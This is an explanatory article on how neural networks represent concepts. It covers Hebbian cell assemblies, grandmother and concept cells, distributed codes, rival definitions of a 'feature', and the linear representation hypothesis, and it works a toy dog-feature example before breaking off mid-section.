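# Features in neural networks: groups of neurons that fire together and the concepts they stand for

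## Neurons, activations and the idea of cells that fire together

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through many small calculations, each of which produces a number. Engineers use a training procedure to set the rules for these calculations instead of writing them by hand. Nobody can look up what the intermediate numbers mean, so interpretability research tries to work it out.

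In a common first explanation, researchers show a network many pictures, some with dogs and some without, and note which of its neurons, the small units that do the calculating, activate only for the dogs. That set of neurons is the network's dog feature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, though researchers have competing definitions of the word. Emmanuel Ameisen, who does interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic, described the method in similar terms on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*. Researchers see which parts of the model activate in different contexts, then switch a part off and check whether the behaviour stops. His example was a language model that reads "Somebody is tall" in English and then in French, with the same neurons active for tallness both times.

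The explanation is a reasonable starting point, but "light up together" covers several different claims, most of which began as hypotheses about brain cells.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron in an artificial network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a stored number that sets how much that input counts, and in which direction), adds up the products and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear function, a whole stack of such units would collapse into one big weighted sum. A simple and popular choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes, work through a small case. The incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its total is

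0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6 = 0.666,

which ReLU leaves as it is. A second neuron reads the same inputs through other weights and outputs 1.57. A third has a total of about −3.02, so it outputs zero.

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A layer is a group of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and its outputs are the inputs to the next layer. The activation vector lists a layer's activations for one input, here (0.67, 1.57, 0.00). It can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The same geometry applies to a layer of 3,000 neurons, although a space with that many axes can't be drawn.

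In a convolutional image network, each unit slides one small set of weights across the picture and produces a map of numbers, one for each position. Feucht and Bau use "neuron" for the entire sliding filter, and note that other researchers call the filter a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in its map. Two papers can therefore report different numbers of dog neurons in the same network only because they count different things.

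Language models such as GPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result back in. Within a layer, attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles one token at a time. The MLP feeds the stream into a wide layer of neurons like the ones above, then adds a weighted mix of their outputs to the stream. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has 768 numbers in each token's stream and 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLPs. A "neuron" in a transformer nearly always means one of these MLP neurons. Each number in the residual stream is a running total from many layers, and no nonlinear function acts on it separately, so there is less reason to expect it to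 mean anything on its own.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The network processes an example, and the training procedure compares the output with the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats, often millions of times. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described how to do this for hidden units, the neurons between input and output. The paper points out that a network with only input and output units has no internal representation, so one would look for a dog feature in the hidden layers. The procedure contains no instruction to build a dog neuron, so if one appears, it is because it helped to reduce the error.

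A brain cell fires by sending out a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which either happens or does not. An artificial neuron instead outputs a number, such as 0.03 or 1.57, so "fires" can only mean that the number is well away from its resting value, which is zero for ReLU. Someone has to choose how far away counts as firing. In one experiment that Feucht and Bau describe, Bau's team looked only at the image regions where a unit's activation was in its top 1 percent. A looser cutoff gives a larger set of "dog neurons" from the same network and pictures.

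### Cell assemblies and grandmother cells

The psychologist Donald Hebb gave the classic account of a concept as a set of cells in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He started from the puzzle that surgeons could remove large pieces of cortex with surprisingly little effect on test scores. He mentions a man with an IQ of 160 or higher after the loss of a prefrontal lobe, and a woman who scored 115 after losing the entire right half of her cortex. Concepts seemed able to survive the death of a great many cells.

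Hebb proposed the cell assembly, a diffuse set of cells that a frequently repeated stimulus slowly binds together, until the set can keep itself active for a moment (he guessed about half a second). He explains the binding with what he calls an old idea, that cells repeatedly active at the same time become associated, so that activity in one makes activity in the other easier. If excitation can reach a point in the assembly by five routes, Hebb supposes that any three might be enough, and he treats no single cell as essential to any perception. *Hebb and Cell Assemblies*, lecture notes from Middlesex University, lists "dog", "cup" and "eat" as concepts with this basis, which is close to the popular account of artificial networks.

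The grandmother cell is the opposite extreme. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, defines it as a neuron that would respond only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus, and traces the name to a story that Jerry Lettvin made up for his students at MIT in the late 1960s. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a person's mother, however she is shown. He destroys them all in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, who can then remember the food his mother cooked but not her. The surgeon next looks for grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same kind of cell in 1967, which he called a gnostic unit.

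The joke about grandmother cells involves thousands of them. Gross allows for many grandmother cells per grandmother if they all respond in the same way, so each duplicates the others. He contrasts this with ensemble coding, in which the cells respond to different things, perhaps one to wrinkles and another to white hair, and only the pattern across them identifies a particular old woman. Both arrangements would look like a group of neurons that fires for grandmother.

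If Lettvin's parable were literally true, we might expect an occasional patient to lose the concept of one familiar person or thing and nothing else. *Grandmother cells* (2016) found no reported case of this. That is some evidence against the literal reading, but it is not decisive, because strokes and injuries destroy patches of tissue, and the cells for one grandmother need not all lie in one patch.

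Horace Barlow, a vision scientist, took a position in between. His 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation* set out five "dogmas". One was that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Another was that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. *Horace Barlow*, an obituary by Sejnowski (2021), explains that Barlow rejected "pontifical" cells, one per object, in favour of a population of "cardinal" cells, each tuned to some combination of the object's features. The terms refer to the church, where many cardinals rank below one pope. Barlow also held that rapid firing in such a cell corresponds to high certainty that its preferred feature is present. In an artificial network, a larger weighted sum does not necessarily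 mean greater certainty, though people who study these networks easily read high activations that way.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The most famous recordings in this debate come from eight epilepsy patients. Doctors had placed electrodes in their medial temporal lobes, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, animals, buildings and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight variants of each picture that had drawn a response. They recorded from 993 units, where a unit is either one cell or a few that the electrode could not tell apart. They counted a response only if it had at least two spikes and was more than five standard deviations above the resting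 average. By this criterion, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded consistently to different views of the same person, landmark, animal or object.

One unit in a patient's left hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, with an average of nearly five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It stayed almost silent for most of the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing, in her Catwoman costume and in the written words "Halle Berry". Visual resemblance can't explain the response to the written name. Another patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a small cluster of that patient's cells fired for both buildings, so the response may have followed what the patient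 thought the picture showed.

However, Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that each person is represented by a single cell. Of the 51 units, 8 responded to more than one individual or object. The team could show a patient only a tiny portion of all possible pictures in half an hour, so a cell that responded only to Aniston did so among just 87 pictures. Because they found a picture that activated a given cell so quickly, the cell probably also responded to other things they had not tried. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, an article by members of the team, considers the extreme version of the hypothesis, in which exactly one neuron responds to a concept. Electrodes that sample about fifty units per session would have almost no chance of finding that neuron among billions, so finding one implies that many neurons respond to the same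 concept.

The team claimed that the code was sparse, meaning that a very small number of neurons would be enough to identify the person in the picture. Quian Quiroga now calls these neurons "concept cells", according to Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain*. Feucht and Bau note that his co-author Gabriel Kreiman has come to doubt this line of work.

### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

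For someone building a network, the same dispute is a design choice. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local if it uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. They use chimpanzees, gorillas and onions as examples. The codes below are invented for illustration, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

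| Concept | Local code (units A, B, C) | Distributed code (units 1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| Onion | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

Unit A represents only chimpanzees, unlike any of the numbered units. Units 1 and 2 are active for both apes, and unit 3 is active for chimpanzees and onions. Odd pairings like this are very common in trained networks.

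Because patterns overlap, what the network learns about one concept affects others. Suppose the network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adding 1 to the connection from each active unit to an output for "likes onions". The chimpanzee pattern now drives that output with a strength of 3. The gorilla pattern drives it with 2, through the shared units, although nobody taught the network anything about gorillas. In the local code, the gorilla gets 0. Hinton and colleagues count this automatic generalization among the main advantages of distributed codes. If other apes turn out to dislike onions, corrections weaken the connections from the shared units and leave the knowledge with the part of the pattern specific to chimpanzees. The drawback is that the onion pattern also drives the output with a strength of 1, through unit 3, even though onions can't like anything. Hinton and colleagues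 call this unwanted spillover interference.

Distributed codes also tolerate damage better. Hinton and colleagues trained a small simulated network to map 20 written words onto their meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which helped to represent many words. It produced the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. With one intermediate unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of another word. A network with one unit per word would have lost one word entirely. The network's tolerance of damage resembles that of Hebb's surgical patients.

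Counterintuitively, units that each respond to a wider range of inputs can also represent a feature more accurately. Suppose each unit is active whenever a point in a k-dimensional space falls within a radius r of the unit's centre. Hinton and colleagues measure accuracy by how many different activity patterns arise as the point moves along a line, and show that with n units it grows in proportion to n × r^(k−1). For a feature with six dimensions, such as an edge with a position and orientation in space, doubling the radius makes each unit less precise but multiplies the overall accuracy by 2^5 = 32. This works only when few features are present at once, because the patterns become impossible to separate when features are crowded together.

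A network with many active neurons may have either a local or a distributed code. Hinton and colleagues concede that a local code in which activity spreads to related units is hard to distinguish from a distributed one, and that the main difference is whether a particular unit serves as a "handle" for the concept. Forty neurons that are active for dogs might be forty copies of a dog detector, one dog detector and thirty-nine units for fur, leashes and lawns, or forty units none of which represents dogs on its own.

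### Three meanings of "fire together"

In the simplest sense, two neurons fire together when both are active on the same input. Given a cutoff for what counts as active, a single photograph is enough to show this. But it is weak evidence of any further connection between them, since many neurons will be active on that photograph for different reasons, such as the lighting or a sofa in the scene.

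Two neurons can also fire together statistically, meaning that across many inputs, one tends to have a high activation when the other does. Whether they do depends on the collection of inputs. If every dog in the collection stands on grass, the grass neurons and the dog neurons will correlate, and counting how often they fire together within that collection cannot separate them.

Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two cells grows stronger when cell A "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" cell B, as quoted in the Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Donald Olding Hebb*. The rule has a direction, because A helps to cause B's activity. The familiar slogan that neurons which fire together wire together omits this direction.

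Shared activity on one input and correlation over many carry over to artificial networks unchanged, and anyone with access to the activations can compute them. The wiring mostly does not. Neurons within one layer of an ordinary feed-forward network, or of a transformer's MLP, have no connections to one another, so an active group cannot keep itself going as Hebb's assembly does. (Some of the networks that Hinton and colleagues studied in 1986 did have such cross-connections, and came closer to his picture.) The learning rule differs too. Write a_i for the activation of the sending neuron, a_j for that of the receiving neuron and η for a small step size. A simple Hebbian rule changes the weight between them by

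Δw = η × a_i × a_j,

so that joint activity strengthens the connection. Training by error propagation, in its plainest form, changes the weight by

Δw = −η × a_i × δ_j,

where δ_j is the rate at which the error would grow if the receiving neuron's total went up. Two neurons that are both strongly active end up with a weaker connection whenever more activity in the receiver would have made the output worse. When neurons in a trained layer do fire together for dogs, the reason is usually that they read the layer before them through similar weights, or that they detect different things, such as fur and floppy ears, which tend to appear in the same photographs.

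## What researchers mean by a feature

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment, and sometimes for the part of the network that represents it, such as a neuron. The paper calls the property the content and the part of the network the vehicle. "This network has a dog feature" normally means that some vehicle in the network has dogs as its content, so two people can disagree about the claim because they have different vehicles in mind. Whether forty neurons that fire for dogs make up "the dog feature" therefore depends partly on the network and partly on how the word is used.

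*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, lists four things in a network that researchers may treat as features: individual neurons, directions in activation space, units learned by a sparse autoencoder (explained below), and components of a circuit, which is a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour. Researchers can change any of these directly. The paper itself defines a feature geometrically, as any subspace of the representation, such as a line or a plane, whether or not it means anything. In causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, researchers instead try to recover the hidden factors in the world that generated the data.

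Four test cases help to tell the definitions apart. The first is "dog", an ordinary concept. The second is a curve at one angle, which people can describe but rarely need a word for. The third is a statistical regularity that nobody has named, such as a combination of texture and background blur that predicts the right answer. The fourth is "dog or Tuesday", which is true of any input that involves a dog or a Tuesday, and looks like junk. Most people would want a definition that excludes only the last.

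### Properties of the input

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, find this too permissive. To them, cat and car look like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures. They also observe that the same features form reliably in different networks, which suggests something is special about them. The definition also doesn't mention the network, so "dog" would be a feature even of a network that had only processed tax returns. One can require that the network represent the property, but then "represent" needs a definition.

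A narrower definition counts a property as a feature only if people can understand it. This includes "dog" and the curve but excludes the unnamed regularity. Elhage and colleagues consider this restriction a mistake, and give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold has discovered a chemical structure that matters for folding, chemists might not recognise the structure at first, but it would be odd to say that the program has no feature for it. "Dog or Tuesday" is also a problem for this definition, because anybody can understand it. To exclude it, someone has to judge that it is not a proper concept, and the definition gives no criterion for that.

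### Neurons, groups and directions

The simplest definition of a feature is whatever a single neuron responds to. This suits curves, since some early neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, clearly detect them. But in a distributed code like the one for chimpanzees, gorillas and onions, no neuron stands for chimpanzees alone, so the network would have no chimpanzee feature even if it recognised every chimpanzee. The definition would also make "dog or Tuesday" a feature if one neuron responded to both dogs and Tuesdays. Elhage and colleagues call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic, and report that neurons with a single meaning seem rare in large language models.

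Single axes are a poor choice of unit in a transformer's residual stream. Suppose we multiply every vector in the stream by an invertible matrix and adjust the weights that write to and read from the stream to compensate. Ignoring normalisation, the model produces exactly the same outputs, but each axis now carries a different mixture of information. Elhage and colleagues therefore keep the word "neuron" for layers with a privileged basis, where some operation, such as applying ReLU to each number separately, distinguishes the axes from other directions.

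*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that groups of neurons may be the right unit if single neurons are not, then turns to more elaborate methods. On the co-firing definition, a feature is a set of neurons that are active on the same inputs. The chimpanzee again has a feature, made up of units 1, 2 and 3. "Dog or Tuesday" counts as a feature only if the same neurons fire for both. Pooling the dog neurons with the Tuesday neurons doesn't produce a feature, because the pooled set doesn't fire together.

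The most common definition today uses directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, defines features as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts". A direction assigns each neuron in the layer a positive, negative or zero weight, so a single neuron is the special case with one non-zero weight. Without the requirement that a direction correspond to an interpretable concept, the definition would admit nearly anything. Even a layer of two neurons has infinitely many directions, and adding a direction for dogs to a direction for Tuesday gives one that responds to either. However, the requirement also excludes regularities that the network responds to but people have not named, and this exclusion depends on people's concepts rather than on anything in the network.

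Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find the directions. This is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts what it calls the technical meaning, in which a feature is one unit in the autoencoder's wide hidden layer. This definition has the advantage that a feature can stand for something nobody has named, but it makes the list of features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the network under study. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good unit for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat transcripts had one. They call the units "latents" because "feature" already has too many meanings.

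### Features by what the network does

Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a different definition in mind, in which a feature is a property of the input that networks reliably dedicate a neuron to once they exceed a certain size. That size depends on the property, so no single network, however large, has to have neurons for all features.

This definition handles the test cases well. Curves qualify because curve detectors turn up in many vision networks above a modest size, and "dog" very probably qualifies too. The unnamed regularity qualifies if it is useful enough, while "dog or Tuesday" presumably never gets its own neuron. But the definition is hard to apply. Elhage and colleagues admit that it is slightly circular, and that it helps least with properties that researchers have only hypothesised or have seen mixed together in polysemantic neurons, which is the usual situation.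 Nobody can train an indefinitely large network to see whether a neuron appears. A large enough network might also dedicate a neuron to one particular training photograph, and few people would call that a feature.

Many researchers seem to want to define features as the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, the basic quantities with which it computes. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network to a compiled program, with the weights as the program, the activations as its memory and the features as its variables. Someone who takes apart a compiled program sees only a long stretch of memory and has to work out which parts hold which variables. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y are, and their meaning comes from how the rest of the program uses them. Olah prefers to define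 features as the "independent units" into which a representation breaks up, although he calls this fuzzy. According to Elhage and colleagues, features are independent only if the meaning of one does not depend on the value of another.

Under this definition, whether something is a feature depends on whether the network computes with it. This applies to "dog" and to the unnamed regularity, and even "dog or Tuesday" can qualify. If a café gives a discount to anyone with a dog, and to everybody on Tuesdays, then a network trained to predict the bill needs to compute "dog or Tuesday", which people would call "discount". Whether a combination is arbitrary depends on the task, so it isn't always a fault for the definition to count one like this as a feature.

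A bigger problem is that one network may have several equally good lists of variables. Elhage and colleagues mention a simple stimulus set from neuroscience, with sixteen items made from four shapes and four colours. A network could have eight neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour, or sixteen, one for each item. If it has eight, a description in terms of sixteen items would still predict its output for every item correctly. Calling the eight variables the real ones because they make a shorter list relies on a standard that the researcher has chosen.

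In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature for a given concept as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curved surface, whose activation predicts the presence or expression of the concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition avoids the search for true variables. Grass neurons that fire in every dog photograph predict dogs, but they are not a feature for dogs if changing them has no effect on what the network outputs about dogs. The definition allows a concept to have more than one feature, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that makes a language model refuse requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal.

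Whether the unnamed regularity counts as a feature under this definition depends on what a concept is, and the review is not quite consistent on this point. It defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, which would include the regularity. A page later, it uses "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, which would exclude it.

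| Definition of a feature | "Dog" | Curve at one angle | Unnamed regularity | "Dog or Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Property that people understand | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Single neuron | If one neuron detects dogs | Yes, in InceptionV1 | If a neuron detects it | If one neuron detects both |
| Neuron group | If a set co-fires for dogs | If a set co-fires for it | If a set co-fires for it | If the same set fires for both |
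| Any direction | Yes, if a direction tracks it | Yes, if a direction tracks it | Yes, if a direction tracks it | Yes, by adding two directions |
| Neuron in a large enough network | Very probably | Yes | If useful enough | Only if a task calls for it |
| Computational primitive | If the network computes with it | If the network computes with it | If the network computes with it | If the network computes with it |
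| Structure that predicts a concept and affects its expression | Yes, if one exists | Yes, if one exists | Depends on "concept" | Depends on "concept" |

### The linear representation hypothesis

A definition of a feature doesn't by itself say how a layer stores many features at once. Most researchers start from the linear representation hypothesis. Write a(x) for a layer's activation vector on input x, d_i for the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) for its feature activation, the number that says how strongly the feature is present. Then

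a(x) = f_1(x) × d_1 + f_2(x) × d_2 + … + f_n(x) × d_n + ε(x),

where ε(x) is an error term that ought to be small. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write the equation without the error, while Barez and colleagues use an approximate equality. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the vector would be some amount of the dog direction plus some amount of the grass direction, plus whatever else is in the picture. The network itself does not have to be linear. Recognising a dog may take a very complicated calculation, and only the last step, from feature activations to the activation vector, is a plain weighted sum.

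As written, the equation holds exactly for any network, because each neuron's axis can serve as a direction and the neuron's activation as the feature activation. It becomes a substantive claim only when the features must meet a further condition, such as that they be meaningful or that only a few be active at a time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) requires that at most K features be active on any input.

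This condition also explains what is wrong with mixtures. If the available directions are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", describing a picture of a cat alone takes half of each, whereas a plain cat direction would be enough. The paper proves a related result. If the inputs include every combination of features, any list of directions that is shorter, even by one entry, and still describes every input exactly must use twice as many entries for some input. This gives a reason to prefer one list over another that doesn't depend on whether people understand it. Real data may not meet this assumption, though, since many combinations never occur.

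The hypothesis combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that each feature is a direction, so as a dog becomes more prominent in a picture, its contribution to the vector grows longer but keeps pointing the same way. The second is that contributions add, so the dog contributes the same thing whether or not the picture also contains a car. Sharkey and colleagues take both claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn.

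Features could add together without each being a single direction. A network might represent the angle of a curve as a point on a circle and add that point, as a vector, to the rest of its representation. Turning the curve would then move the point around the circle instead of stretching the vector. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites several studies that found such circles and lattices in small networks. In a network like this, the angle is a two-dimensional feature, and "a curve at one angle" is a position on it rather than a feature itself. The subspace definition of Joshi and colleagues allows for such features, unlike the direction definition. Earlier versions of the linear hypothesis required every feature to be one-dimensional, and Sharkey and colleagues regard that requirement as refuted.

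Features could also be directions that don't add together. A dog alone might always push the vector one way and a car alone another way, while a picture of both produces a vector that is not the sum of the two. A detector built from pictures of dogs alone could then miss a dog beside a car. Even when features add exactly, their sum doesn't show which features belong together. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis as a layer representing a set of features by a weighted sum of vectors, and a set has no structure. A picture of a red square and a blue circle therefore has the same set of features as a picture of a blue square and a red circle.

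*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, the equation above, from linear accessibility, which requires that the next layer can recover each feature's activation with a weighted sum of its own. The weights for reading a feature need not match the direction used for writing it. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles, reading along the "cat" direction also picks up some of the "happy" feature, but weights at right angles to "happy" avoid this. Researchers do not always say which property they mean. The speaker in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* counts at least three distinct things that people have studied under the name "linear representation".

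Researchers have decent reasons to expect something like the linear representation hypothesis to hold. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron which compares its input with a template fires more as the match improves, so the size of its activation reflects the strength of the feature. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas other formats would need more layers. What the network learns about a direction can also carry over to inputs unlike those it trained on. Experiments support a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have linear representations. The evidence includes successful probes (simple classifiers that read a concept from activations) and steering along single directions. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the strong version, in which all concepts have linear representations,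 is false for some models.

The directions may not mean anything to people. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats the idea that they do as a separate assumption, since a network could use a linear format for features people can't understand, or some other format for features they can.

### Human concepts or the network's own computation

Researchers can do everyday work without a settled definition of a feature, because hardly anyone disputes that a concept like "dog" counts as one. Sharkey and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a satisfactory formal definition, but that even confused concepts can be useful. The disagreement that affects research in practice is over where the list of features should come from. In concept-based work, researchers start with a concept and look for a part of the network that matches it. In reverse engineering, they take the network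 apart and then try to work out what each part does.

The best argument for starting with the network is that networks often solve problems in ways nobody would guess. Sharkey and colleagues describe image classifiers that relied more on the texture of an elephant's hide than on its shape, and that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, by a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect. Someone who begins with the concept "fish" could easily find neurons that fire for photographs of fish and never notice that those neurons are responding to fingers. A list of human concepts contains only what people thought to put on it, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about what an AI system might be doing unnoticed.

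Claims about human concepts, on the other hand, are much easier to test. If someone says that a structure represents dogs, others can show the network more dogs, or suppress the structure and see whether the network still recognises them. It is less clear what would show that a set of variables is the network's own. Joshi and colleagues argue that several incompatible explanations commonly fit all the available evidence, and that experiments narrow these down to a class of equivalent explanations rather than a single true one. People also tend to ask questions in human terms. Someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users needs an answer about deception, which a complete list of unlabelled units would not provide.

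Joshi and colleagues describe two standards for a claimed feature. It is ontologically faithful if it corresponds to something that is really there in the network's computation, and instrumentally adequate if it is good enough for prediction and control. They complain that much research implicitly claims the first but demonstrates only the second. A direction that steers a model towards honesty isn't necessarily a variable that the model normally uses, and finding a good label for a sparse autoencoder unit doesn't make it one either. For now, researchers can apply only the concept-based definitions to large models, though many hope to find features that meet the computational definition.

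### What the co-firing definition leaves open

Some researchers define a feature as a group of neurons that fire together. Like definitions by neuron or by direction, this one specifies what in the network represents a concept, but it leaves open whether features are human concepts or the variables the network computes with. Researchers usually start with a human concept, such as dogs, and look for neurons that fire together in response to photographs of dogs. A researcher can instead compute which neurons tend to be active together across unlabelled inputs, and then has to work out what each group represents. Even these groups may not be the variables the network computes with.

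Besides the cutoff for firing and the choice of inputs, a list of neurons omits how much each neuron counts, although one may respond strongly to every dog and another barely clear the cutoff. It also gives no rule for interpreting activity in only half the group, which might mean a faint dog, a wolf or a coincidence. Neurons that fire together for dogs may also fire together for cats and horses, so the definition needs a further condition about what the group ignores. It also includes no test of whether later layers use the group.

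The two descriptions differ most when two concepts share a neuron. Suppose a picture contains a dog and a car, and one neuron belongs to both groups. From the lists, we can conclude only that this neuron should be active, as it would be for either object alone. Under the linear representation hypothesis, its activation is the dog's contribution plus the car's, apart from the error term. Either contribution may be negative, so a neuron on both lists could be inactive in a picture that contains both objects.

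## A dog feature with numbers: from a set of neurons to a direction

An invented layer of four neurons can show what a list of neurons leaves out. One neuron responds to fur, one to snouts, one to floppy ears and one to wheels. A researcher is unlikely to find neurons this tidy in a real network. The table gives each neuron's average activation over many photographs of each subject.

| Photographs of | Fur | Snout | Floppy ears | Wheels |
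|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wolves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cats | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

None of the four neurons responds to dogs as such, so if this layer represents dogs at all, it does so through a combination.

### The dog feature as a set

Suppose we count a neuron as on when its activation is above 0.3. The average dog turns on the fur, snout and ear neurons, so the dog feature is the set {fur, snout, ears}. The average car gives {wheels}. Cats and wolves both give {fur, snout}, even though the snout neuron is more than twice as active for wolves. The set records only which neurons are on, so activations of 0.4 and 0.9 count the same.

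Moving the cutoff changes the sets. At 0.5, the cat's set shrinks to {fur}, and all three animals have different sets. At 0.75, the dog's set loses ears and becomes identical to the wolf's. At 0.05, all three sets are {fur, snout, ears}. The network is the same throughout, and its next layer receives the activations themselves, not a list of which ones passed our cutoff.

Researchers sometimes work with sets of neurons without numbers attached. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) ran 63,800 short programs through a small language model trained on Python code to find the neurons associated with 106 programming concepts. A "neuron" in this study is one of the 2,048 numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream. A neuron stayed on the list for a concept only if its activation was far enough from zero in most variations of the prompt. To exclude any that merely respond to a word such as "import",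 Wilam also ran the model on the same words in comments, strings and variable names, and removed the neurons that were also active there.

For six simple statements, including `import` and `break`, about 30 percent of the list remained after this subtraction in one of the later layers with a cutoff of 0.001. With a cutoff of 0.5, 62.5 percent remained, or 10 of 16 neurons. The ranking of concepts by this percentage stayed stable across cutoffs, so the sets reflect something real about the model, but the percentage means little without the cutoff. Wilam also chose a favourable case, because most neurons in this model output exactly zero on any given input. In an ordinary network, the line between on and off is more arbitrary. The study did not test whether the model depends on the remaining neurons.

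### The dog feature as a direction

A direction gives each neuron a weight instead of a place on a list. One simple way to get the weights is to subtract the cat averages from the dog averages, which researchers also do in real networks:

(0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0) − (0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0) = (−0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0).

To score a photograph, we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. For the average dog, this gives

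−0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0 × 0 = 0.79.

The average wolf scores 0.42, the cat 0.17 and the car 0. The midpoint between the dog and cat scores is 0.48, and with that as the threshold, only the dog counts as a dog. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls a score combined with a threshold a concept detector. A single neuron in the next layer could do the same job with these four weights and a fixed −0.48 added to its total. ReLU would then set its output to zero for the wolf, cat and car.

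Because the snout neuron now counts in proportion to its activation, wolves score as more doglike than cats, a difference that the set didn't capture.

The fur neuron fires strongly for dogs and belongs to the dog set, but its weight is negative because it fires slightly more for cats. Fur is good evidence that a photograph shows a dog rather than a car, but if the choice is between a dog and a cat, a very high fur activation is weak evidence for the cat.

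Weights also matter when one photograph produces stronger activations than another. Imagine a sharp close-up of a cat in which every activation is 1.8 times the cat average, or (1.62, 0.72, 0.18, 0). If we simply add up the activations of the neurons in the dog set, this cat gets 2.52 and beats the average dog, which gets 2.4. A great deal of fur has made up for the missing ears. On the direction, the same cat scores only 0.31. (The original on/off rule gets this cat right as well, since its ear activation is still below 0.3.)

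The direction can also misclassify images because its score depends on the overall strength of the activations. A wolf photograph with activations 1.2 times the average scores 0.50 and is classified as a dog. A faint dog at half strength scores 0.40 and is missed, although the set would have detected it because all three neurons are still above 0.3. Dividing each score by the length of the activation vector removes the effect of overall strength, but then a faint dog in the background can score as high as a dog that fills the picture.

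Some mistakes happen whether the feature is a set or a direction. A German shepherd has upright ears, so its activations might be (0.8, 0.9, 0.1, 0), which differ from the wolf's only by 0.1 on the fur neuron. No rule based on these four neurons could reliably tell the two apart. The network would need another neuron that responds to something else about dogs, such as a collar or a curled tail.

### The neurons that fire for dogs and the weights that detect them

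Subtracting averages gives the average change in activations when a dog replaces a cat. It may not give the best weights for telling dogs from cats, because individual photographs vary and neurons often vary together.

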